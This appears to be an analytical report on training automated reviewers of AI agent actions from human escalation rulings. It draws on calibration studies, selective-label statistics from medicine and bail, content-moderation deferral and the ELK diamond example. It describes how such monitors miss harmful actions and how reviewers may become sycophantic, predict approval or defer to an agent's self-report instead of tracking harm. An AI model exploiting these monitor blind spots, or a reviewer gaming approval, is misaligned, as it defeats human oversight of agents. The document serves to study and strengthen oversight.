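Here *p* is the true split of opinion among the experts, *m* is the current estimate of that split, *y* is the next label, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term on the right is real disagreement among experts. The second is the judge's uncertainty about the split, measured as the information the next label is expected to give about it. Labels shrink only the second term. Cases are usually escalated based on the total on the left, which can be high for either reason.

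Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose biases were known exactly. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Lail's estimator then updated the prediction with up to ten actual rolls. These updates reduced estimated ignorance from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's own randomness barely changed. The model's stated confidence did not track its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice with no description and 0.4 for dice with a weak hint, although the predictions were equally far off in both cases.

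The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could be sent for new labels, choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so an organisation can get most of the benefit without estimating ignorance, by not seeking many rulings on the same kind of case.

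For the branch deletion, 0.6 may be a perfectly calibrated forecast of the next adjudicator's ruling, but the organisation still hasn't decided whether the deletion is allowed. Someone has to set the standard, perhaps by revising the reviewer's instructions. If most escalations are like this, feedback will improve the reviewer much less than you would expect from the number of rulings.

### Refitting the scores

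The lightest form of feedback leaves the model alone and changes only how the organisation translates its raw scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, a standard method, works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

Engineers choose *a* and *b* to fit the labelled cases. Temperature scaling sets *b* to zero, so it only moves scores towards or away from 50%. Both methods need few labels because they estimate only one or two numbers, and neither needs access to the model's weights.

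Small numbers of human labels do help. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fitted a related correction to six language-model judges, using between 20 and 320 human ratings at a time. On two benchmarks, averaged over the judges, the corrected scores had lower calibration error, higher accuracy and lower cross-entropy (another penalty for misplaced confidence) than the raw scores. Putting labelled examples in the judges' prompts worked poorly by comparison.

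Corrections become less reliable when the cases change. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarisation. In their main experiment, with eight small judges and eight tasks, Platt scaling from another task gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 34% of transfers. With 16 labels from the new task, this fell to 12%. Temperature scaling was safer in both cases, at 13% and 9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, Platt scaling from another task was harmful on average, while 16 labels from the new task helped by about as much.

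These percentages are rough, because each transfer had only 24 test items. Almost all the labels came from answer keys and automatic tests, so 16 human rulings would be noisier and probably less useful. Better probabilities also did not guarantee better decisions. At a fixed acceptance threshold, a Platt correction fitted on other tasks raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold. An organisation that refits its scores also has to check its thresholds.

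A still lighter option is to change only the escalation threshold. Li and colleagues did this with about 100 labels from each new workload. When they chose the threshold that looked best on those labels, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 was about 45%. Requiring a safety margin for sampling error cut that risk to about 5%. In a live test on two harder workloads, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy, but only by escalating 74% of cases. Those cases went to GPT-6 rather than to a person, and few organisations could have people rule on such a large share.

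### Meta's continuous recalibration

Meta fed moderators' rulings back into its automated scoring on a large scale years before language-model reviewers were common. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose which posts its roughly 15,000 moderators should review. Many separate models scored each post for violations such as nudity and hate speech, but their scores were not comparable. The system divided each model's scores into ranges and used the severity moderators found to estimate how to rescale each range. It updated these estimates every five minutes and gave older rulings less weight because violating content kept changing form.

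A post got a label only if a moderator reviewed it. If the system had sent moderators only the posts it already rated as bad, it would never have collected the labels needed to detect that one of its models was scoring too low. It therefore added a bonus to uncertain estimates, so that moderators also saw posts that were useful mainly for the information their labels would provide.

In an August 2021 test covering about two million reviews, the new system raised Meta's main measure of moderation by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). That measure combines the severity of the content with the views it would have received, so it doesn't measure calibration. Part of the gain may also have come from combining many specialised models, since the older system used a single general one. Still, this is the clearest case of human rulings continuously improving a deployed system, and it depended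 on deliberately reviewing posts that a simple escalation rule would have skipped.

### A probe on the model's activations

A probe is a small model that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a case. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of a judge's output to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score and left the judge unchanged.

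For a judge built on Llama 70B, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.025 on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers gave an error of 0.208 and took about ten times as much computation. On JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark that the probe had not been trained on, the error was 0.077 with the probe and 0.145 with stated confidence.

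On RewardBench, which is easier, the order reversed, and stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe (0.045 versus 0.067). Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution, which worsens calibration where the judge is nearly always right, and they argue that caution is welcome where errors have serious consequences. That is reasonable for a reviewer of agent actions, up to a point. Escalated cases are harder than average, so a probe trained on them could easily be underconfident on routine ones and fill the queue with harmless actions.

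Probes also need more labels than refitting does. The training data here came from a collection of about 23,000 labelled comparisons. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI and Anthropic have for their own reviewers but a customer who uses the model through an interface does not.

### Fine-tuning on experts' corrections

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, is the most demanding option and the only one of these that can teach the reviewer to tell apart cases it used to confuse. *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a task much like review, which was deciding from titles and abstracts which medical articles belong in a survey of research on causes of death. A language model screened 3,833 articles without seeing the experts' decisions and disagreed with them on 1,346. For each disagreement, an expert wrote a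 note on what was wrong with the model's reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model on the reasoning, the notes and the correct decisions, and tested it on 1,000 other articles, of which 166 were eligible.

| Training | Eligible articles missed | Ineligible articles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning, no human input | 6 | 325 |
| Correct decisions only | 15 | 106 |
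| Decisions and reasoning, 100 notes | 13 | 108 |
| Decisions and reasoning, 500 notes | 6 | 137 |
| Decisions and reasoning, all 1,346 notes | 6 | 119 |

Human input clearly helped, mostly by removing ineligible articles. Increasing the notes from 100 to 500 halved the number of missed articles, and adding the other 846 didn't reduce it further. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of a few articles could be due to chance.

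Most of the notes overturned a decision to include an article, so the fine-tuned model also learned to revise its reasoning mainly toward exclusion. This usually helped. When it revised its reasoning on an ineligible article, it wrongly included the article only 1% of the time, compared with 21% when it did not. But it also missed 6 eligible articles, 4 of which it had been going to include before it revised its reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding notes that confirm correct inclusions.

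Escalation in Codex and Claude Code would produce even more one-sided corrections, because people there mostly rule on denials, so nearly all their corrections would be towards approval. A reviewer trained on these corrections could learn to approve when it reconsiders a decision, which is the more dangerous direction.

CARF measured errors, not calibration, and states that the model's probabilities are not calibrated estimates. It reports that the versions with fewer notes were less certain of their decisions, including the wrong ones. Lowering the cut-off for inclusion to 20% therefore recovered missed articles more efficiently for those versions than for the one with all the notes. More feedback seems to have made the model more certain without making its remaining mistakes easier to catch. That is a reason to refit the scores on fresh labels after any fine-tuning.

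### A correction that fits only the escalated cases

All of these methods can improve calibration on cases like the labeled ones, but applying the same correction to other cases is risky. Suppose that escalated cases scored at 0.6 prove harmful 30% of the time. The log-odds of 0.6 are 0.405 and those of 0.3 are −0.847, so the engineers subtract 1.25 from the log-odds of every score. The reviewer is now calibrated on those cases. But an action that it scored at 5% and never escalated now gets 1.5%, although nobody has checked any actions of that kind. If the system makes a backup only before actions scored above 2%, these actions now run without one.

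This correction is one of many that fit the rulings on escalated cases equally well. Each row below is a version of Platt scaling that does so.

| *a* | *b* | Escalated case, formerly 60% | Unescalated case, formerly 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 0.63 | −1.10 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.30 | −0.97 | 30% | 14% |

Escalated cases with a range of scores, say from 0.4 to 0.8, would help estimate *a* within that range. Applying that estimate at 5% would still assume that the same straight line continues that far.

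Whether to believe the first row depends on why the escalated scores were too high. If the reviewer was prompted to err on the side of blocking, all its scores may be too high, and lowering them all by the same amount is plausible. If the reviewer didn't recognise the company's own servers, that is no reason to lower its scores for actions that don't involve servers. Rulings on the escalated cases alone are often not enough to tell which explanation is right.

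No method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two populations that look identical until someone labels them. In one, a quarter of the cases are positive, and in the other, three quarters. Any procedure must give the same score in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Weighting the labelled cases to resemble the unlabelled ones helps only if some labelled cases already resemble them. But a modest number of new labels would show which of the three rows in the example is right. Among 200 randomly chosen actions that the reviewer had scored at 5%, about 3 would be harmful under the first row, 10 under the second and 27 under the third.

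### Calibrated to what

A score calibrated for one question can be wrong for another. Lyu and Thompson's workers rated responses from 1 to 9, with 7 or more counting as acceptable. When the researchers recalibrated the judges to predict the average rating and then counted how many responses reached 7, the typical error in the share of acceptable responses was still 10.7 percentage points. Recalibrating the judges to predict the probability of a rating of 7 or more cut that error to at most 0.1 points. A reviewer whose scores track the average severity of harm could likewise be far off on the probability of a disaster.

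However, a constant that used no input from the judge matched the overall share about as well as the recalibrated judges did. Those judges explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, although some of the rest is noise because each response had only one rating. An organisation that reports a small calibration error should therefore also report a Brier score and compare it with the score from predicting the average rate for every case.

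The correction also depends on whose rulings it is fitted to. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three trained annotators score customer-service calls that two language models also judged. On safety around irreversible actions in the telecom calls, all three annotators gave high scores, and the first annotator's were four to six times the models', so a correction would be large but reasonably stable across annotators. On the number of turns an agent needed to recover from a mistake, the annotators' averages in one condition were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction fitted to the third annotator's scores would be almost four times as large as one fitted to the first's.

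An automated reviewer's calibration target could be actual harm, a breach of the written policy, lack of permission from the user, or whether an adjudicator would approve. A log of approvals and denials directly supports calibration only to the last of these. The second premise therefore holds only for a named target and a named population of cases, for which a few dozen to a few hundred reliable rulings can make the reviewer's scores more accurate. "The reviewer is calibrated" is too vague to act on, unlike "Of the shell commands that reached an adjudicator in October with a score near 30%, a later security check found 30% harmful." The second claim is enough to set a threshold for those commands, but it does not justify changing the score of an upload that nobody reviewed.

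## What is missed when only escalated cases are labelled

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases were labelled. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the basic difficulty that people who want to improve on an existing way of making decisions have to evaluate the replacement with data the existing way produced. Rulings on escalated cases always have this problem, because the automated reviewer, or a rule around it, chose the cases. The third premise of the argument for feedback is that what the reviewer learns from these rulings carries over to cases no human saw.

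Most of the safety benefit of training an automated reviewer on human rulings depends on the reviewer then catching harmful actions it would otherwise have passed. The organisation already has the adjudicator's decision on each escalated case, so training on the ruling prevents no further harm in that case.

### The misses in 10,000 actions

Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 actions, and adjudicators rule correctly on everything it escalates.

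| Reviewer's decision | Actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 500 | 100 |
| Blocked outright | 100 | 90 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 47 |

The reviewer passed 47 of the 237 harmful actions, so the miss rate of its automatic decisions, counted over all harmful actions, is about 20%. Only 0.5% of the passed actions are harmful, compared with 20% of the escalated ones, but the reviewer passed so many actions that they include nearly half as many harmful ones as the escalation queue.

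The 500 rulings contain none of the 47 misses. On their own, they are compatible with any number of misses from 0 to 9,400, or a miss rate anywhere from 0% to 98%. More rulings of the same kind would not narrow that range. If engineers trained the reviewer on all 500 and the next version decided every such case correctly by itself, the queue would disappear, but the miss rate could still be 20%.

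A random audit finds misses. If the organisation sends each passed action to a person with a probability of 5%, people review about 470 of them and find 2.35 harmful ones on average. Each harmful action found represents 20 harmful passed actions, so the average estimate of the total is 2.35 × 20 = 47.

### Three ways for labels to go missing

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) uses a standard statistical classification of missing labels. In the category names, "at random" does not have its everyday meaning.

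- **Completely at random:** whether a case gets a label has nothing to do with the case. A random audit works this way.
- **At random:** the chance of a label depends only on things the model can see. Escalation by score is like this, because the reviewer computes the score from its own input. So is a rule that sends every `git push` to the user.
- **Not at random:** the chance of a label depends on the true answer, or on facts that only humans saw. An incident report exists because harm occurred. A user asks for a retry because they know something that the reviewer didn't.

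If labels are missing at random, the labelled cases with a given input are representative of all cases with that input, so the measured frequency of harm is correct at every score that has labels. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, whose predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision. Escalation by score has this advantage only inside the band of scores that it escalates, because cases outside the band get no labels.

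Codex and Claude Code probably produce many labels of the last kind. Users choose which denials to retry, and they can see more than the reviewer can. The agent may also stop to ask because of a tool output that Claude Code's classifier never receives.

### From biopsies to bail

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate screening tests. A biopsy is the definitive test for many cancers, but doctors mostly perform biopsies on patients whose screening test was abnormal. Researchers therefore know the true state of few patients with normal results, and counting only the biopsied patients gives a wrong estimate of the screening test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes named this verification bias and published a correction for it in 1983.

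Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, and 40 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

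*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the correction, which uses the proportions of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. Two thirds of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan is about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with a normal scan is 50. This lowers the estimated sensitivity to 67/117, or 57%, and raises the estimated specificity, the share of healthy patients the scan clears, from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore misses many more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than it first seemed to.

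Researchers often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and another found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2017 under the name "selective labels", using bail decisions as their setting. Courts find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, so a model trained on past outcomes learns from released defendants alone. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe the problem as a difference between two probabilities. The organisation wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts, but it gets P(*Y*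 = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the same chance among people for whom the human decision *D* allowed the outcome to be observed.

Judges also notice things that the record leaves out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring these facts makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations of them misleading. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using disagreement between judges, since a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have jailed.

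In one respect, the problem is easier for automated reviewers than for courts. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a passed action runs and usually leaves a log that a person can check a day later. Passed actions lack labels because no one has asked people to label them.

### Weighting a random sample

The calculation that recovered the 47 misses is an example of inverse-propensity weighting. Let *m* be 1 if an action is a miss and 0 if it is not, and let π be the probability that the action went to a person for review. The estimated number of misses is

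Σ *m*ᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the reviewed actions

An action with π = 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of entering the sum and counts 20 times if it does, so on average it counts once. To estimate an average, such as accuracy, you also divide the result by the sum of the weights 1/πᵢ. The Begg and Greenes correction weights patients by group in much the same way. One in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of those biopsied patients counts ten times.

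The method works only if every case has some chance of review and the organisation knows that chance. Escalation by score violates the first condition, because an action that passes has no chance of review, and no weight can correct for that. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that human decision-makers often violate it too, because no outcome is ever observed for the cases they find easiest. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Estimating the chance of review from past data is risky if past decisions to review depended on facts outside the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only by assuming adequate overlap and labels missing at random, and can offer only a range if the decision-maker saw more than the algorithm.

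When the organisation draws the sample itself, both conditions hold by design. The remaining difficulty is variance. In the example, the estimate of 47 misses has a standard deviation of about 30. Taking the other 190 harmful actions as known, a single 5% audit would produce one of these results:

| Misses found | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 9% |
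| 1 | 20 | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 40 | 17% | 27% |
| 3 | 60 | 24% | 21% |
| 4 | 80 | 30% | 12% |
| 5 or more | 100 or more | 34% or more | 8% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening. In their 500-patient example, finding 2 cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would give a corrected sensitivity of 77%, and finding 1 would give 87%. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered that to 70%.

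They also simulated screening programmes with 5,000 patients, in which doctors verified 10% of patients and mostly chose those with high test results. The test's true ranking ability was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, about as precise as a fully verified study with 100 patients. Verifying 60% of patients was no better when nearly all the extra checks went to people with high results. Similarly, thousands more rulings on cases escalated by an automated reviewer would not make an estimate more precise if it depends on two or three misses among the cases the reviewer passed.

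Corbin and colleagues simulated how selection distorts other measures of performance. In one simulation, cases closer to the model's decision boundary were more likely to be labelled, which is roughly what happens when cases are escalated by score. The model's true ranking ability was 0.84, but it appeared to be 0.68 among labelled cases. Its true accuracy was 75%, but it appeared to be 63%. Weighting the labelled cases recovered the correct values on average.

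They then trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three common laboratory tests, and simulated an alert that told doctors not to order a test if the model was already confident of the result. Every simulated doctor followed the alert, so the easy cases lost their labels, and the models' apparent ranking ability fell by up to 20% although the models had not changed. They proposed withholding a small random share of the alerts and weighting the resulting labels. The size of the effect could be different in a working hospital, where doctors might not always follow the alert.

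Rulings on escalated cases can therefore make a reviewer look both better and worse than it is. It looks better because the rulings include none of its misses, and it looks worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones because the easy actions are absent. If the reviewer improves and stops escalating easy cases, its agreement with adjudicators may even fall. An organisation that tracked only this agreement rate could retrain or replace a reviewer that was getting better.

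### When people rule on what the reviewer cannot see

So far the labels have been incomplete but correct for the cases that have them. If people choose cases using facts that the reviewer lacks, correct rulings can teach it something false. Let *a* be the chance that a harmful action gets a ruling and *b* the chance that a harmless one does, among actions that look the same to the reviewer. Then

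odds of harm among ruled actions = odds of harm among all such actions × *a*/*b*

Suppose a reviewer blocks uploads to unfamiliar storage buckets, and half of these uploads are harmful. Users ask for a retry when they recognise the bucket as their company's, so they retry 60% of the harmless uploads and 6% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 blocked uploads, they would retry 30 harmless ones and 3 harmful ones, so 9% of the retried uploads are harmful, compared with 70% of the rest. If the reviewer's input doesn't show who owns the bucket, a model that learned perfectly from the rulings on retried uploads would put the risk of every such upload at 9%.

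Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe what may be a real case of this in heart medicine. Their models read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by catheterisation, an invasive test. When a patient's ECG is normal, doctors usually order the test only for another reason, such as worrying symptoms or a blood result. Patients with normal ECGs who get the test are therefore unusually likely to be ill, so a model given only the ECG can learn to treat a normal ECG as a bad sign.

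The researchers took three ECG models that others had pretrained on large collections of recordings, and trained them further on emergency patients who had been catheterised, to predict who would need a stent or bypass. Among catheterised patients, who accounted for 2,400 hospital visits, the models' ranking ability was between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Among patients who had not been catheterised, who accounted for about 66,000 visits, it was 0.38 to 0.48 for the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days. These scores are below chance, so patients the models scored higher tended to have fewer events.

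The comparison is confounded because the outcome differed as well as the patients. Untested patients have no record of whether an artery was blocked, so the researchers used cardiac events instead. Another model, trained at a different hospital to detect unstable angina (which often doesn't show on an ECG), scored 0.31 on cardiac events among untested patients. But it scored only 0.40 on the same outcome among catheterised patients, so some of the reversal probably comes from the substitute outcome rather than selection.

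A simulation with known probabilities removes this doubt. When testing was strongly targeted and 70% of disease was undetectable from the model's input, ranking ability among untested patients was 0.38. Weighting the cases by their chance of being tested made no difference when the researchers estimated that chance from the same input. Ranking ability rose to 0.64 when they used the true chance, which took into account clinical signs missing from the input. Training the model only on the kind of disease its input could reveal also raised ranking ability to 0.64, without any weighting.

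The real data were consistent with that last result. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG reached 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients. Similarly, an automated reviewer could be trained only on rulings whose reasons appear in its input, or the missing information could be added to the input. Both are possible only if adjudicators record their reasons. If the reason was "the company owns this bucket", the bucket would be added to the list of trusted infrastructure. If it was "this script prints the API key", the ruling could go into the training set, provided the reviewer had seen the script.

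### Choosing cases for what their labels teach

An organisation can pick the cases whose labels would be most useful instead of auditing at random. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) modelled this mathematically for social media. They quote Meta as saying in 2022 that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. In the model, posts of various types arrive over time. The AI sees only a post's type, while a human who reviews the post learns exactly how harmful it is. The system decides whether to leave each post up for now, whether to queue it for review and which queued post people should review next.

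If the platform knows how harmful each type tends to be, a good rule is to queue a post when

β × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per period if no human corrects the AI's decision, *ℓ* is how long the post will stay in circulation, *Q* is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and β is a constant that sets how much waiting the platform tolerates. When the platform has to learn *r* from reviews, the usual approach is an optimistic estimate, set deliberately high for types with few reviews. Meta's moderation system, which Avadhanula and colleagues described, uses a similar uncertainty bonus.

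Lykouris and Weng prove that this bonus is sometimes not enough. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but a video circulates for only 1/96 as long as a text post. Text posts fill the queue first, and even under the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video is worth less than reviewing one more text post. With high probability, people never review any videos, so the AI has no data on them and leaves them all up by default. The rule fails because it counts only the benefit of a review for the post under review and leaves out the benefit of the label for every later video.

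They add a second, "label-driven" queue, which people review before anything else. When this queue is empty, a post enters it if the reviews so far leave real doubt about whether posts of its type are harmful on average. The number of posts that enter it grows only with the logarithm of time, so the extra labels take little reviewing time in the long run.

This would be a good way to discover that a reviewer is wrong about a whole category, such as uploads to a new kind of service, but it is much less suited to finding rare exceptions. In the 10,000-action example, 0.5% of passed actions are harmful, so with a blocking threshold of 1%, passing them is right on average. Once the system was confident of this, the label-driven queue would stop taking passed actions. The 47 misses would then continue unless the system's types were fine enough to separate them from the harmless actions. The model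 also assumes that human reviewers are never wrong, whereas the testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands.

### Filling gaps with expert agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling in the missing labels from past human decisions. They used data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. The county's records show whether a child was later removed from home, but only for calls that led to an investigation. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. Where the model predicted less than a 5% chance of an investigation, they treated the staff's judgment as the true label, reasoning that experts who nearly always agree are probably right.

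On the real data this changed little, because staff rarely dismissed calls so predictably. In a partly artificial version of the data, staff confidently and correctly dismissed many calls. A model trained only on investigated calls was badly wrong about the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal these errors.

The later paper *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) adds a check that agreement doesn't come from one person who handled all the cases of a kind. It estimates how much each prediction would move if a single expert's decisions counted slightly more. In simulated hospital triage with 20 experts, using agreement this way raised ranking ability from about 0.80 to 0.86. Ranking ability was still 0.82 when half of the experts turned away every woman, but it fell to 0.60 when all of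 them did, because the method had copied their bias into the labels. The decisions alone can't show whether experts agree because they know something or because they share a mistake.

The method is awkward to apply to automated reviewers because no human ruled on the actions they passed. An organisation would have to use logs from before it had a reviewer, when users ruled on every prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts approved about 95% of dangerous commands, which is about the level of agreement at which the hotline method starts to treat people's judgment as reliable. Rulings from a few security engineers would be a safer source, but if the organisation pays for those, it may as well have the engineers audit a random sample.

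### Whether a capable model generalises anyway

A language model doesn't need a label for every kind of case. Its training data includes a great deal about leaked credentials, so one ruling about a password in an escalated upload might make it more likely to flag passwords in uploads it would otherwise have passed. This is the best reason to think the third premise could hold despite everything above.

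Rulings on escalated cases could plausibly improve the reviewer's judgement of the actions it passes when the facts that settle a case are in the model's input and its mistakes on passed and escalated actions have the same cause. Misjudged consent, the main cause of the misses that Anthropic examined, seems to meet both conditions, so clear rulings on what a request covers could well help with passed actions too. But rulings after a denial mostly correct the reviewer towards approval. They would teach it about requests it had read too narrowly, while the misses came from requests it had read too broadly.

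Generalisation is much less plausible when the deciding fact is missing from the input, as with a script the reviewer never opened. Greater capability doesn't fix this. In the ECG simulation, the misleading score was exactly right for tested patients, so a better learner would only have reproduced it more closely. The three pretrained ECG models also failed on untested patients, but this is weak evidence about language models, because an ECG model has no information about why doctors order tests. A language model could in principle take into account that users retry the uploads they recognise, particularly if its instructions explained how the training cases were chosen.

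Rulings alone can't confirm that retraining has worked. Suppose two retrained reviewers both agree with all 500 of the adjudicators' rulings. One has learned to spot leaked credentials, and its misses fall from 47 to 10. The other has learned that adjudicators usually say yes, and its misses rise to 150. Holding back some of the rulings as a test set would not distinguish them, because the held-back cases came through the same escalation process.

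Comparing two versions of a reviewer takes fewer labels on passed actions than measuring how many misses either one makes. Engineers can run both versions on the same logged actions and see where they disagree. An action that both versions pass counts equally toward each one's misses, so it doesn't affect the difference. Suppose the new version would stop 60 of the 9,400 actions the old one passed, and would pass 30 that the old one blocked or escalated. Reliable rulings on those 90 actions are enough to calculate how many misses the new version removed and how many it added. The total number of misses remains unknown, because the misses that both versions share are among the other 9,340 passed actions, which haven't been labelled.

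## Learning what people approve instead of what is right

The fourth premise of the argument for feedback is that the reviewer learns the standard rather than the adjudicators' habits. If the reviewer has only learned to approve, a modest audit of passed actions would probably reveal the problem. The problem is harder to detect if the reviewer has learned exactly which requests adjudicators let through, because it then agrees with them almost everywhere, including on the cases they get wrong.

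### Three answers to one request

An approval-predictor estimates whether a person would approve a case. Sycophancy means making a judgment less accurate by shifting it towards what a person believes or wants to hear. A reviewer can have either fault without the other.

Suppose an agent asks to run `./publish.sh`. The reviewer has read the script and found that it uploads a folder containing a file of passwords to a public website. Adjudicators see only the command and the agent's description of it, "publish the documentation", and approve 80% of requests that look like this. The user has written, "This one's harmless, please let it through." The organisation approves anything scored below 10%, blocks anything above 50% and escalates the rest.

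| Reviewer | What its score tracks | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The probability of harm | 97% | Block |
| Approval-predictor | The share of adjudicators who would deny | 20% | Escalate |
| Sycophant | What the user seems to believe | 3% | Approve |

Suppose the user had written, "This one makes me nervous." The script is the same, so the accurate reviewer's score stays at 97%. The sycophant's score jumps, and it blocks the upload because the user is nervous, which is a bad reason. The approval-predictor's score changes only if the message influences adjudicators. Engineers can test for sycophancy by changing what someone says they believe about a case while keeping the facts the same.

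A reviewer can be sycophantic towards the adjudicator as well, for instance by dropping a correct denial as soon as the adjudicator questions it. It can also defer to the agent under review if the agent writes that it has already checked the script.

Predicting adjudicators' approval is different from flattering users, and can even make a reviewer harsh. If adjudicators distrust every command that requests administrator rights, the reviewer will block the harmless ones too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction between bias that comes from the rater's own state and a preference for answers that agree with the user, though a model can learn both from its training data. Predicting approval becomes a form of flattery when adjudicators tend to give users what they want, because the best way to predict their rulings is then to work out what the user wants.

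### Why training favours the approval-predictor

Training reduces a number called the loss, which here measures the difference between the reviewer's score and the adjudicator's ruling and doesn't take actual harm into account.

So when adjudicators share a mistake, a reviewer scores better by reproducing it than by being right. Suppose adjudicators deny 20 and approve 80 of 100 harmful requests like the one above. The accurate reviewer's 97% gets a Brier score of 0.75 against those rulings, while the approval-predictor's 20% gets 0.16 (lower is better). The order reverses against actual harm, with 0.001 for the accurate reviewer and 0.64 for the approval-predictor. If such mistakes make up 5% of all rulings and the two reviewers tie on the rest, the approval-predictor's overall advantage is only about 0.03, but nothing in the rulings offsets it.

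The argument also assumes that shared mistakes are likely in escalated cases, which is only partly true. They are plausible when harm is hidden, because the adjudicator may not have opened a script that the reviewer read, and may have seen the reviewer's verdict before ruling. They are much less plausible when the reviewer was unsure only because it lacked a fact that the user has, such as who owns a storage bucket, since the user is usually right about that.

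On questions of hidden harm, training on human rulings rewards a reviewer more for predicting approval than for being accurate. But it may still not produce a reviewer that predicts approval. Training may stop before the model learns the adjudicators' mistakes, or what the model has already learned about leaked passwords may outweigh a few wrong labels.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

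Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the best-known version of this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond gone and the camera hacked, so the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the model must have represented the hacking internally.

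To extract that information, the researchers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on human answers to cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence. This training could produce at least two quite different reporters.

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into terms that people use, and answers from that.
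- The **human simulator** works out what a person who watched the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

Both reporters answer yes if the diamond is safe and the video shows it, and no if a thief takes it in full view. On every case that people judge correctly, the true answer is also the one a person would give, so the two reporters have the same loss and the training data cannot favour either. They differ only when the camera is hacked in a way people can't detect, in which case the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

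This assumes perfect labels. When labels contain errors, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it copies those errors. Christiano and colleagues write that learning the direct translator therefore in some sense requires "zero systematic error". They add that if 10,000 examples were enough to train it, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Ordinary rulings on permission prompts have a much higher error rate.

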